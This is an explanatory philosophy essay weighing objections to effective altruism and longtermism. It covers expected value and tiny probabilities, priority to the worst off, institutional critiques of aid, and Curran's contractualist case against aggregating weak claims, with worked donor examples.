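# Moral objections to effective altruism and longtermism: tiny probabilities, discounting the future, and whose values AI should follow

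## The argument to be judged

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with given resources, and acting on the answer. The name also refers to a social movement whose members give money or choose careers with that aim, mostly in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly to what we should do now, and strong longtermism is the view that they matter most. Effective altruism and longtermism are separable, since an effective altruist can fund malaria nets without considering the far future.

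GiveWell, a charity evaluator at the centre of the movement, reported that $303 million, or 71 per cent of the funds it directed in 2025, went to programmes outside its list of top charities, which implies a total of about $427 million. In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Coefficient Giving, one of GiveWell's main funders and known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, announced a further $175 million on top of the more than $1 billion it had already committed.

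### The definition and the drowning child

In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019), one of the movement's founders, gives the most careful definition, which combines an intellectual project with a practical one. The intellectual project is to use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to "maximize the good with a given ...", and the practical project is to use the findings to try to improve the world. He tentatively takes "the good" to be welfarist, meaning that outcomes are good or bad because of how well lives go in them, and impartial, meaning that everyone's well-being counts equally.

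This definition does not oblige anyone to give. MacAskill deliberately left out a duty of sacrifice, partly because 80 per cent of the movement's leaders surveyed in 2015 did not want one, and partly so that people of almost any moral outlook could join in. A later encyclopedia entry, *Effective altruism* (MacAskill and Pummer), adds that the project must not violate side-constraints, limits on what one may do to people even for a good end. *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (Chappell, 2023) also separates the project from utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is always the one that produces the most well-being. Chappell holds that helping others effectively should be one of a person's central projects, but need not be the only one.

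Effective altruism is hard to object to when defined this way. But a project is neither true nor false, so defending the definition settles little. A donor who accepts it still does not know where to send her money. The claims that can be true or false are the ones people bring to the project or reach by pursuing it.

The best known of these is older than the movement. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) asked what a passer-by should do if he sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. Wading in will muddy his clothes, but almost everyone agrees that he must do it. The case supports the following argument.

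1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so.
3. People in affluent countries can prevent such suffering and death by giving money, and much of what they would give up is of no comparable importance.
4. So they ought to give.

Singer also offered a milder version of the principle in the second line, which says we must prevent *very* bad things when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. This version still applies to most spending on luxuries. Much of the dispute is over whether the pond differs from a distant famine in a morally relevant way. Singer holds that neither distance nor the presence of other people who could help but don't makes a moral difference, so giving is a duty rather than charity.

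Singer's pond has only one child in it, so the case bears on whether to help and how much to give up, but not on which of two rescues to choose when only one is possible. MacAskill's definition is about that choice and does not address whether there is a duty to help. To conclude that people *ought* to give to the *most effective* cause, one needs something from both, as well as a way to compare rescues that may fail.

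### Expected value and a donor's choice

The usual way to compare options is by expected value, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one option saves ten people for certain, and another has a 1 per cent chance of saving 2,000 people and otherwise saves nobody.

- Sure option: 1 × 10 = 10 lives
- Gamble: (0.01 × 2,000) + (0.99 × 0) = 20 lives

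The gamble has twice the expected value of the alternative. Its expected value of 20 is an average over many imagined repetitions. No single gamble saves exactly 20 people, and 99 times in 100 the gambler saves no one.

In January 2025 GiveWell estimated that its most cost-effective programme, which gives vitamin A supplements to children, saved a life for about $3,500. At that price a donor with $1 million would save about 286 people. A press guide to giving, *Want to help save the most lives possible?*, reports GiveWell's range for the charities it recommends as $3,500 to $5,500, and at the upper end she would save about 182. GiveWell (2017) warns that such estimates have many limitations, and it also weighs an organisation's track record and the strength of the evidence. So the 286 is an expected number too, but unlike in the gamble above, the donor can be fairly confident of saving somebody.

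Her alternative is to spend the $1 million on reducing the probability of human extinction. We can assume, purely for illustration, that this lowers the probability by one in a trillion, and that humanity, if it survives, will number 10 billion lives a century for the next billion years. Over those 10 million centuries there would be 10¹⁷ lives, and one trillionth of that is 100,000 lives saved in expectation. By expected value, the second option is 350 times as good as the first. It would still be better unless the change in probability were smaller than about one in 350 trillion.

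The arithmetic is correct and easy to check. But in all but one case in a trillion, the donor's money prevents no extinction, and 286 people she could have saved die. Whether she should accept the result depends on the assumptions used to express the two options as comparable numbers.

### The case for longtermism

Longtermists reason about all of humanity's resources much as the donor reasoned about her million. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, set out the standard case in three claims, but we need a fourth to conclude anything about which option is best.

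1. Future people matter morally.
2. There may be very many of them.
3. We can affect their prospects.
4. The best option is the one with the greatest expected value.
5. So the best options open to us are often those that do most for the far future.

The fullest defence of longtermism is *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021). They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society or a philanthropist should spend money that could go to any cause, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future. They also claim that every such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They define the far future as beginning about a hundred years from now.

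To establish this, Greaves and MacAskill compare the most good that money can do in the near term with the most it can do in the far future. Suppose the best far-future benefit, obtainable without net harm in the near term, is ten times the best near-term benefit. An option that achieves 90 per cent of the greatest overall benefit can get at most 10 per cent of that greatest benefit from the near term, so it must get at least 80 per cent from the far future. The argument therefore needs a real option whose far-future benefit is large enough relative to the best near-term benefit. For the near term, they use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives for each $100.

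Each premise looks modest, and each involves a moral choice that its wording does not bring out.

*Future people matter.* Hardly anyone denies this outright. Few would think it acceptable to bury broken glass in a wood because the child who will step on it is not yet born. The donor's calculation requires much more. It gives a life in the year 500,000,000 the same weight as a life today, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument would fail with even a modest rate of pure time preference, which counts welfare for less merely because it comes later. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, a shorter version of the case, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley openly state the moral premise that the importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. The calculation also gives people who will never exist if humanity dies out the same weight as children who will die of malaria.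 That follows from the total view, on which an outcome is better the greater the sum of welfare in all lives ever lived. Many people who care about future generations do not hold this view.

*There may be very many of them.* How many is in part a question for astronomers and demographers. Greaves and MacAskill offer three estimates of the expected number of future lives. The smallest is based on humanity staying on Earth for a million years. The largest, which they still regard as conservative, includes the possibility of settling space and of conscious digital beings. The three estimates give very different answers when applied to the donor's one-in-a-trillion change.

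| Future lives | Where the number comes from | Expected lives from $1 million | Compared with saving 286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate | 100 | about a third |
| 10¹⁷ | The donor's assumption: Earth for a billion years | 100,000 | 350 times |
| 10¹⁸ | Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate | 1 million | 3,500 times |
| 10²⁴ | Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate | 1 trillion | 3.5 billion times |

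On the restricted estimate she should buy the vitamins. The larger figures come mostly from scenarios that may never happen. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that a credence of only 0.01 per cent that humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected number, whatever one thinks of the other possibilities. The moral choice lies in treating the number of people as a measure of importance. A future with a thousand times as many people is a thousand times more important only if benefits to different people add up without limit, so that enough of them outweigh any claim that one person could make. Someone also has to decide whether to count digital beings at all.

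*We can affect their prospects.* Most effects of most actions fade or become impossible to foresee. Greaves and MacAskill answer that some do not, because the world can settle into a state that lasts. Their clearest example is extinction, since an extinct species does not come back. The other is a future controlled by a superintelligent AI system, whose goals could persist for as long as civilisation does. They work out what $100 would achieve in several fields. Spent on preparing for pandemics, it would be worth 200 million lives on their main estimate of the future, 200 on the low one and 0.02 on the restricted one, which is slightly less than it would achieve if spent on bednets. Spent on making AI safe, it would be worth 100 lives even on the restricted estimate, the most cautious of the three. But they say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for the AI figure, so the option that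 does best on the most cautious estimate also has the weakest evidence. The figure also dates from 2021, when they could still describe such work as extremely neglected, and they were unsure whether strong longtermism would hold in a world that spent heavily on its causes.

Improving someone's prospects also requires a view of what makes prospects better. Greaves and MacAskill judge outcomes by total welfare and assume that future lives will, on average, be well worth living. A donor who cares about justice for its own sake, or who puts relieving misery before creating happiness, could accept all their forecasts and still rank the options differently.

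*The best option is the one with the greatest expected value.* This premise counts every probability in strict proportion to its size, however small. Applied without limit, it leads to what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that a large enough prize at any probability, however tiny, is better than any sure good. Greaves and MacAskill list this worry among the weakest points in their case, along with the cost-effectiveness figures and our cluelessness about the long-run effects of what we do. They reply that a society spending billions can shift the odds by amounts nobody would ignore, such as one in 100,000. They admit that the case is less clear for an individual giving $10,000, and the donor's one-in-a-trillion chance is far smaller than any probability they defend.

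Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, observe that the standard case for longtermism concerns a small set of risks and a small set of choices. It could be sound and still leave most decisions in life, and most public policy, unchanged.

### What is best and what we ought to do

The conclusion so far is about which options are best. Philosophers call such claims axiological, and call claims about what we ought to do deontic. A utilitarian can infer the second kind of claim directly from the first, because she thinks the right act is the best one. Most people are not utilitarians. They think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with his organs, and a mother may save her own child instead of two strangers, even if the outcome is worse in both cases.

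Greaves and MacAskill therefore give a separate argument. One ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious constraint stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. Today's most important decisions meet those conditions, so one ought to choose a near-best option in them. By the earlier argument, that means an option that is near-best for the far future. They note that their first premise is close to Singer's milder principle. It has the same appeal, since people in wartime accept that they may have to give up luxuries, and even life with their families, because so much is at stake.

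The donor fits the conditions well. She has already decided to part with the $1 million, so the extinction option costs her no more than the vitamins, and neither requires her to wrong anybody. But she has no assurance that this sort of value can create a duty. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the principle that high stakes override other moral considerations. He also draws on the non-identity problem. Our choices change which people will be born, so someone who lives in a worse future often has no complaint, because he would never have existed in the better one. If duties of beneficence are owed to particular people, even a vast amount of good might create no duty. Karri Heikkinen makes a related point about views on which small benefits to many people do not add up to a strong claim. He argues that defenders of strong longtermism would do better to challenge such views directly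 than to try to accommodate them.

Schmidt and Barrett point out that the standard case requires only a weighty duty to promote the good, which other duties can sometimes override. This duty is enough to support the weaker conclusion that the far future is one of our key priorities, though it does not settle how to rank the far future against saving people now. Chappell goes further by separating guidance from blame, arguing that some generous acts are better than others even when nobody can demand them of us, and that a sensible person has reason to pick the best. On that view, the donor who saves 286 children has done something admirable that no one has standing to criticise, but if the four premises are true, she has also passed over an option 350 times as good.

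## Deciding what good to promote, and whether justice is left out

When the donor compares 286 children with 100,000 future people, she gives every life saved the same value. Effective altruists usually measure good this way, though they add up welfare rather than lives. Gabriel, in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, calls this the thick version of effective altruism. Its supporters hold that we should always produce the greatest total welfare, and that tools such as cost-effectiveness analysis can measure the results. The thin version leaves open what counts as good.

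The total amount of welfare does not depend on how it is distributed, who made the decision, or whether the recipients had a right to what they got. Supporters of the thick version care about these things only for their effects. They tend to favour giving money to poor people because a dollar buys more welfare for someone who has little money, but this gives them no reason to prefer a poor person's gain in welfare to an equal gain for someone better off.

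### Priority to the worst off, and what people are owed

Gabriel's main objection from justice runs as follows.

1. Benefiting people matters more the worse off they are.
2. The cheapest gains in welfare often go to people who are poor but not the poorest.
3. Effective altruists rank options by total welfare alone.
4. So they will regularly pass over the people with the most urgent claims.

The second premise is that the very poorest people are expensive to help. They often live in remote places, lack skills, and suffer from chronic illness or disability, so they need several kinds of help at once. Gabriel imagines a donor choosing between two programmes. One works with literate men in cities and lifts many of them out of poverty. The other works with illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside, who are worse off, but it raises overall welfare by less.

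Suppose, for illustration, that each grant costs $100,000 and we measure welfare on a scale from 0 to 100. The city grant raises 200 men from 30 to 40, a total gain of 2,000 units at $50 per unit. The rural grant raises 120 people from 10 to 20, a gain of 1,200 units at about $83 per unit. If we simply add up the gains, the city grant does more good. Someone who gives priority to the worst off multiplies the rural gains by a weight, and the grants tie when that weight is 2,000 ÷ 1,200, or about 1.67.

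We can avoid choosing the weight arbitrarily by replacing each person's welfare with a function that rises more slowly as welfare increases, such as the square root or the logarithm, and then adding up the results. With natural logarithms, a rise from 10 to 20 counts for 0.69 and a rise from 30 to 40 counts for 0.29, so each rural gain counts for about 2.4 times as much as a city one. The scores below can be compared within a row but not between rows.

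| Rule for adding up | Weight of a rural gain | City grant | Rural grant | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 2,000 | 1,200 | City |
| Sum of square roots | 1.5 | 169 | 157 | City |
| Sum of logarithms | 2.4 | 58 | 83 | Rural |

Two donors can both believe in giving priority to the worst off and still fund different grants, because the belief has no practical consequence until they decide how much priority to give.

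Chappell responds to a version of this objection from Oxfam GB's chief executive. In 2016, the chief executive said it would be wrong to fund schooling only where it is cheap, as in Bangladesh, because that would abandon children in South Sudan. Chappell replies that on a limited budget some children will go without whatever Oxfam does. If it teaches 100 children in South Sudan when it could have taught another 1,000 in Bangladesh, 900 more children go without. He is right that a child out of school in Bangladesh is no better off just because other Bangladeshi children have places. But much of his example's force comes from the ten-to-one ratio. To choose South Sudan, a supporter of priority would have to give each child's schooling there more than ten times the weight, far more than under either rule in the table. The ratio between the two grants is only five to three, so a modest extra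 weight is enough. Chappell concedes in a footnote that critics could develop an interesting case about fairness, although he thinks they have yet to do so.

Equality is a separate reason to care about distribution. Gabriel describes two needy villages, in different countries, that don't know about each other. A donor can help both equally or produce slightly more total welfare by spending everything on one. The inequality would cause no resentment or other bad effects, but many people would still think it unfair for one village to get everything.

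Gabriel thinks effective altruists can accommodate much of this. They could use equality and priority to break ties, which would be common given the margins of error in their estimates, and they could offer egalitarian donors a separate analysis with distributional weights. Halstead, Schubert, Millum and colleagues (2017), in *Effective altruism: an elucidation and a defence*, object that he construes effective altruism too narrowly, since it is much broader than utilitarianism applied to global poverty. If they are right, the third premise is false of the project, though it may still be true of much of what its members do.

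Giving priority to the worst off makes little difference to the donor's original choice. Children who die of malnutrition are among the worst off people, but if she counts each of their lives five times, the extinction option is still 70 times as good as the vitamins. She would have to count each life more than 350 times to reverse the ranking.

But weights cannot capture everything people mean by justice. Darwall's *Money, Justice, and Effective Altruism* begins with John Stuart Mill's admission in 1861 that the idea of justice had always been one of the strongest obstacles to utilitarianism. Part of the obstacle is that we owe some things to particular people. In *The Problem with Effective Altruism*, Mounk retells a story, which he suspects is exaggerated or invented, about an Oxford graduate student who never returned a classmate's toaster. The student explained that he "ran the numbers"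 and found his time was better spent on his thesis. The classmate is not badly off, so giving extra weight to the worse off does not support her claim, which rests on the toaster being hers. Crary (2021), in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, argues that acting rightly sometimes means giving people what they are owed even when this conflicts with benevolence, and that in such cases the lower welfare does not make the result morally worse.

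Chappell suggests a truce in which people first meet their special obligations, provided these are limited, and then use what is left to do the most good. But these obligations may not be limited. *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* (Lechterman 2020) cites an estimate by the philosopher Thomas Pogge that features of global institutions which we could change deprive the world's poor of nearly $1 trillion a year. Private donations from rich countries to developing ones came to $64 billion in 2014. If affluent people share responsibility for losses on that scale, they may owe far more than most of them would ever give, and their money should go to the people they have harmed. A donor could not repay a debt to people alive today by protecting people in the year 500,000,000. This objection threatens longtermism more than any plausible priority weight does, but it requires showing that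 the donor, or a society she must answer for, did the harm. Chappell also denies that justice automatically takes precedence, and thinks that neglecting the global poor for the sake of local obligations might itself be unjust.

### Political causes of poverty

If institutions cause much of the harm, a donor might do more good by changing them. Critics of effective altruism base a second argument on this point.

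1. Severe poverty persists mainly because of bad political institutions and unfair international rules.
2. Effective altruists compare options with methods that work best on small, separate interventions.
3. So they direct money to symptoms and away from causes, and may help the causes to persist.
4. So they fail to do the most good.

Lechterman supports the first premise with cases in which governments eliminated a disease. Yamanashi, a Japanese prefecture that had suffered from the parasitic disease schistosomiasis for four centuries, declared it eradicated in 1996 after a campaign by local governments. In 2018 the World Health Organization certified Paraguay free of malaria and credited government policy. For the second premise, he considers randomised controlled trials, in which researchers give an intervention to one randomly chosen group and compare it with another. Researchers can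 randomise which villages receive bednets, but not which public health system citizens live under. A donor who insists on the strongest evidence will therefore rarely fund institutional reform.

In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a review of a book by MacAskill, Srinivasan calls effective altruism "profoundly individualistic". She thinks effective altruists take the world as given and look for piecemeal improvements. She argues that they could not work out the expected value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary, because they would have to put a value and a probability on an unrecognisably different society.

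McMahan (2016), in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, accepts the description but denies that it is a criticism. He argues that an individual is neither a community nor a state, and has to decide what to do given what others will do. Some people should work on reform while others relieve suffering now, and nobody condemns a doctor who treats war victims for failing to abolish war. Chappell answers Srinivasan with a dilemma. If the total evidence, including history as well as trials, suggests that working for systemic change is the better bet, effective altruists should do that. If it does not, the critics have no grounds for calling it better.

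The dilemma works against critics who claim that reform does more good, as Lechterman does. He points out that a large enough gain can make up for a small chance of success, and that China's agricultural reforms have been credited with lifting 800 million people out of poverty. A reform that would save a million lives is expected to do more good than the vitamins if the donor's $1 million raises its chance of happening by more than about one in 3,500. Whether or not that is realistic, the reasoning is the same as in the case for preventing extinction. A critic who argues for reform on these grounds cannot dismiss longtermism merely because it relies on a small chance of a large gain.

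The philosopher Alexander Dietz has suggested that the critics are really objecting to the neglect of what we ought to do collectively. On that reading, showing that an individual's donation does the most good she can do alone would not answer them. Berkey (2019), in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, replies that this is not a plausible interpretation of the critique. Crary counts Berkey among the defenders who admit that effective altruists have sometimes relied too heavily on quantifiable evidence, but who think effective altruists can correct this mistake by their own principles.

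The movement's charity recommendations give the critics some support. Crary looked at the nine groups that Animal Charity Evaluators, a charity rater in the movement, recommended in 2019. Eight worked on farmed animals, and six of those mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The evaluator said it was more confident about the short-term effects of such work than about the long-term effects of changing the system. This is one organisation's list from one year, and a taste for measurable results cannot explain everything the movement does, because its members also fund efforts to prevent human extinction, which nobody can test in a trial. Rubenstein offers another explanation in *The Lessons of Effective Altruism*. She thinks leading effective altruists see the world in terms of individual need and welfare and give too little attention to power, exploitation and oppression,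 so they judge political work unpromising before looking at it closely.

More political spending would not necessarily satisfy the critics. Lechterman warns that effective altruists would be drawn to superficial policy changes, whose results are easier to measure, and that money from affluent donors could drown out poorer people's voices. Rubenstein cites an American law requiring companies to show that minerals imported from areas near the conflict in the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not finance it. American and Congolese activists have argued that the law did little to curb the fighting and made life much worse for miners.

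### Who decides, and what happens to local government

Donors in rich countries choose which problems to address in poor ones, and the people affected cannot vote the donors out. This worries critics for two reasons.

1. People who depend on a stranger's discretion for vital goods are not fully free, even if the stranger is generous.
2. Foreign donors who choose by their own measures have this kind of discretion over the people they help.
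3. Free services from abroad also reduce the pressure on governments to provide their own.
4. So even aid that works may wrong the people it helps, and may leave their country worse governed.

The first premise comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Lechterman argues that donors hold similar power over recipients when they can withdraw support because new research favours another programme. He cites interviews with 60,000 people in 50 countries, in which those in severe poverty tended to name powerlessness, shame and humiliation as their chief concerns, ahead of physical pain or material discomfort. But much of their resentment was towards local authorities, and Lechterman admits it is unclear how their complaints correspond to the philosophical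 idea. The interviews also do not show that parents would refuse vitamins for their children because a foreigner had paid for them.

Recipients could still have more say. Gabriel describes a village that needs a water system. Contractors would build a better one, but villagers who build their own may value it more, maintain it for longer and learn skills they can use again. An evaluator who inspects both systems on the day they open would miss these benefits. Rubenstein complains that effective altruists discuss poverty among themselves and have few ways of learning from poor people or from activists who work with them. She would like a counterpart to GiveWell that compares charities rigorously but also considers fairness and the empowerment of the people affected.

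The concern about government is empirical. Lechterman cites the philosopher Leif Wenar and the economist Angus Deaton for the claim that free health services from abroad reduce the pressure on states to finance their own, and adds that these services attract skilled staff away from public agencies. He also found that in 2016 GiveWell had "little sense of how important a concern this is" for its leading bednet charity. McMahan finds little of value in the philosophers' criticisms but takes the economists' much more seriously. He notes that when aid agencies provide what a government should, a dictator can spend more on weapons and soldiers, and he says effective altruists must not ignore such claims.

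None of these critics estimates the damage, and a donor needs an estimate. A grant that saves 286 children would do no good on balance only if the harm to local institutions were as bad as 286 deaths. If the objection applies only to foreign aid, smaller harms strengthen the case for longtermism, which most of the critics would not welcome. For example, if weaker government cancels half the benefit of the vitamins, the extinction option becomes 700 times as good as the vitamins instead of 350.

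### What cannot be counted

Critics also argue that measurement distorts the choice of goals. They reason that effective altruists can compare very different projects only by using a common unit, and that any such unit omits things that matter. In its early years the movement relied heavily on the disability-adjusted life year, which health economists use to compare treating illness with prolonging life. Gabriel imagines two national plans for HIV. One spends the whole budget on condoms, while the other spends 90 per cent on condoms and 10 per cent on drugs for people who already have the virus. The first saves more lives, but most governments and populations facing the epidemic have rejected plans that leave the sick untreated. Gabriel suggests that people value living in a society where they can hope for treatment if they fall ill.

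Hope of this kind is part of how well a life goes, so the example shows that the unit was a poor measure of welfare. A better measure could include hope, and GiveWell had already moved away from the unit by the time Gabriel wrote. Chappell argues more generally that if a preference for measurable results does harm, anyone trying to do the most good must correct for it. He adds that rough estimates are acceptable, since effective altruists are willing to estimate how bad human extinction would be and could equally estimate the harm done by racism. But they can correct only for harms they notice, and Rubenstein observes that randomised trials are poor at detecting slow and diffuse political effects, so she thinks evaluators need to listen to people with direct experience of the problem.

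Even with perfect information, different goods may conflict, and someone has to decide how much each is worth. Griffith Review's *Uncanny virtue* (2026), an essay subtitled "The moral bankruptcy of effective altruism", describes a 2009 talk in which Singer said that animal welfare, economic justice and environmental impact all bear on what we should eat, and that they are often hard to reconcile.

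Crary thinks that better measurement will not help. She argues that we can recognise what matters in a social situation only from within it, with the right sensitivities, whereas effective altruists try to judge it from a detached standpoint. She concludes that talk of doing "the most good" is confused. But she allows that benevolence is one part of morality, and that within it we can speak of better and worse states of affairs. A donor choosing between two health grants is already acting from benevolence, so the donor can still ask which grant helps more. Crary's argument counts against using that comparison to decide what morality as a whole requires.

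### Whether the weak version recommends anything

Chappell claims that the core principles survive all of these objections, and says he would call them truisms if people did not neglect them so widely. He defends only the principles and deliberately sets aside how the movement behaves. Rubenstein thinks this lets the movement off too lightly, because people who judge everything by its consequences should answer for their own movement's consequences, including the unintended ones. Wenar went further after Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had been one of the movement's largest donors, was sentenced for fraud. Schliesser (2024) reports in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* that Wenar published an essay whose subtitle called for putting Bankman-Fried's "ruinous philosophy" on trial too. Schliesser found the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's reply "rather sensible". Chappell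 dismisses guilt by association, and warns that a critic who talks one person out of giving an extra $50,000 a year causes about ten deaths annually. That figure assumes that the aid works as well as GiveWell estimates, which is part of what the critics dispute.

The principles are least open to objection when they leave "the good" undefined, but then they give very little guidance. In *Effective Justice*, Crisp and Pummer (2020) discuss a possible movement that would pursue justice the way effective altruists pursue welfare. Supporters of either movement could agree to do the most good, and so could donors who disagree about the two grants. A donor who adds up welfare should fund the men in the city, and one who adds up logarithms should fund the widows and disabled people in the countryside. Telling both donors only to do the most good does not settle which grant to fund, and it does not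 answer Gabriel's question.

The weak version still rules out some choices. Rubenstein repeats MacAskill's comparison between training one guide dog for a blind person in the United States and paying for operations that would save 500 people in a poor country from going blind. Helping the 500 is better for total welfare, priority to the worse off, and equality, because there are more of them and they are probably poorer. She also describes Carol Sue Snowden, a librarian in Ohio who lived frugally and left her savings to the local library and seven schools. Most people would admire her, and few would ask what else the money could have done. Effective altruists do ask, and Rubenstein agrees that we should, despite her criticisms of them. The weak version therefore offers a distinctive criticism of how most people give, but it doesn't settle the choice between options that are each best on some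 reasonable view of the good.

The basic claims of effective altruism leave open the donor's main choice, which is what good to promote. Mounk reduces the movement to the claims that donations can do a great deal of good, that affluent people have good reason to give generously, and that they should think hard about where their money will make the most difference. He finds these claims "virtually impossible to contest" but wants the movement to abandon longtermism. Chappell accepts the same claims and argues that everyone should agree, at least in principle, that the long-term future is important.

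## Deciding whether large numbers outweigh claims, rights and ties

Even if the donor decides that the good she wants to promote is saving lives, she still has to decide whether 100,000 expected lives outweigh 286 children. Her calculation relies on aggregation, adding up benefits to different people so that many small ones can outweigh a large one. Many moral philosophers reject aggregation in at least some cases, and some of them doubt longtermism for that reason.

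### Taurek's drug and Scanlon's transmitter room

In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek denied that numbers count even when everyone stands to lose the same thing. He imagined having a drug that six people need to survive. One needs the whole supply, and the other five need only a fifth each. Almost everyone would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance of surviving. He reasoned that nobody suffers five deaths, because each of the five would lose one life, just as the sixth person would. If Taurek is right, the donor has no more reason to save 286 children than to save one.

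Few philosophers go that far. A more common view is that numbers matter when people stand to lose comparable things, but not when a great loss to one person competes with trivial losses to many. T. M. Scanlon's best-known case supports this view. Jones is trapped under fallen equipment in a television station's transmitter room, getting painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him now only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match that has an hour left. Most people think the rescuers should free him immediately, however many viewers are watching.

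Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, uses a starker case. A driverless train is heading for an unconscious man, and a bystander can stop it with a lever, but this will make all the passengers late. It seems wrong to let the man die, however many passengers there are. Curran gives two reasons for refusing to add up the delays. No passenger suffers the sum of them, so no one's loss compares with the man's. Weighing lateness against his life also fails to take seriously what he stands to lose.

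A complete ban on aggregation also has a drawback. It would have us save one person from death and leave ten others to become quadriplegic, because the one has the strongest single claim. Supporters of limited aggregation therefore add up only some claims. They count a weaker claim against a stronger one only if it is close enough in strength, and they call such claims relevant.

Curran takes a test of relevance from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. A smaller loss counts against a larger one only if someone could permissibly refuse to bear the smaller loss to spare a stranger the larger one. Nobody may refuse to suffer a headache to save a stranger's life, so headaches never count against a life. But a person may refuse to become quadriplegic to save a stranger's life, so enough cases of quadriplegia can outweigh a death.

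### Curran's argument from weak claims

Contractualism fits these judgements most closely. It requires an act to be justifiable to each person it affects. More exactly, an act is right if it conforms to a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Curran explains in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that the theory's verdicts come mostly from two restrictions. People can object to a principle only because of what it does to them, not because it lowers total welfare. We must also compare their objections one at a time, without adding them together.

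Her argument against longtermism runs as follows.

1. The strength of a person's claim to our help depends on how much difference we can make to her.
2. We cannot control the far future with much confidence, so we can usually offer each future person only a tiny chance of a benefit.
3. So each future person's claim is very weak.
4. Very weak claims do not add up to outweigh a very strong one.
5. So when we can rescue someone from almost certain death, we should do that instead of slightly improving the prospects of any number of future people.

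Curran sets aside the non-identity problem and assumes that future people have claims just as living people do. Their claims are weak only because we can do so little for each of them.

She illustrates the argument with a philanthropist called Arthur, who can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and his money would halve that risk. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment. But it improves each citizen's chance of survival by only one in two million, while the treatment takes each patient from almost certain death to almost certain survival.

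The donor's extinction option is more extreme. It might benefit 10¹⁷ people, but each of them has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of benefiting. On Curran's view, the donor shouldn't multiply the two numbers to get 100,000 lives.

One might reply that the risks longtermists worry about are often much larger than one in a million. Curran answers that the size of the risk matters less than the size of the reduction. If humanity faced a one-in-six risk of extinction and the donor could lower it by only a trillionth, each future person's claim would be just as weak. Curran allows that we can do some things for the far future with confidence, such as leaving money in trust, and that future people's claims may deserve extra weight if they will be very badly off.

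### Judging claims before or after the risk resolves

The third step of Curran's argument depends on when we assess people's claims, *ex ante* or *ex post*. To assess them *ex ante*, we ask how an option changes each identified person's prospects. To assess them *ex post*, we consider how things might turn out and ask what the people who end up badly off could claim, whoever they are.

*Ex ante* and *ex post* assessments of people's claims can conflict. Curran imagines a million people, exactly one of whom, nobody knows who, will die of a disease unless they all take a pill that causes nausea. For each of them, nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death, so *ex ante* the pill is in nobody's interest. *Ex post*, one person has a claim to be saved from certain death, and the others can complain only of nausea.

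The donor's vitamins raise the same difficulty, even though they save children now. They are also a gamble for each child who takes them, because most of the children would have survived anyway. Suppose $1 million reaches 500,000 children and 286 of them survive because of it. Each child's chance of survival then rises by about one in 1,750. A third option is an expensive treatment that would use the whole $1 million to cure one dying patient.

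| Use of $1 million | Strongest claim *ex ante* | Claims *ex post* | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing one patient | Almost certain rescue | 1 at almost full strength | 1 |
| Vitamins | 1 chance in 1,750 | About 286 at almost full strength | 286 |
| Preventing extinction | 1 chance in a trillion | 10¹⁷, each at a trillionth of full strength | 100,000 |

The donor should cure the patient if she looks only for the strongest claim *ex ante*. If she judges *ex post*, she should buy the vitamins, because contractualists can save the greater number when the competing claims are equally strong. If she adds everything up, she should try to prevent extinction.

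The vitamins do better *ex post* because the children's risks are largely independent. The donor will never know whom she saved, but she can be fairly confident that she saved somebody. Extinction, by contrast, happens either to everyone or to no one. Arthur's research saves 50 lives in expectation, but it will save either 100 million people or none. He therefore cannot tell the ten patients that he let them die because he expected 50 other people to live. Curran counts 100 million *ex post* claims and cuts each one by 99.99995 per cent.

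Limited aggregation does not help the longtermist if these claims are too weak to be relevant. To show that they are too weak, Curran describes Harry, who sees a child choking across a road with poor visibility. Crossing carries a very small risk that a car will kill him, but he would be wrong to stay where he is. So, by Voorhoeve's test, a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a near-certain death. The example is convincing for one person's risk, but it applies less clearly to millions of people whose tiny risks will together cause many deaths. Curran relies on the fact that linked risks will probably cause no deaths.

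Kacper Kowalczyk suggested to Curran that one could reverse the order, first asking whether the harms are comparable and then discounting the claims for improbability. Extinction would kill people, as malaria does, so the future claims would be relevant and would add up to 100,000 lives. Curran replies with the case of a new flight path over an island with one inhabitant. It would save many travellers a lot of time but create a tiny risk that a falling plane kills the islander. If we compared the harms before discounting, his death would exclude the travellers' convenience from consideration, and we could never impose even a tiny risk of death for the sake of smaller benefits.

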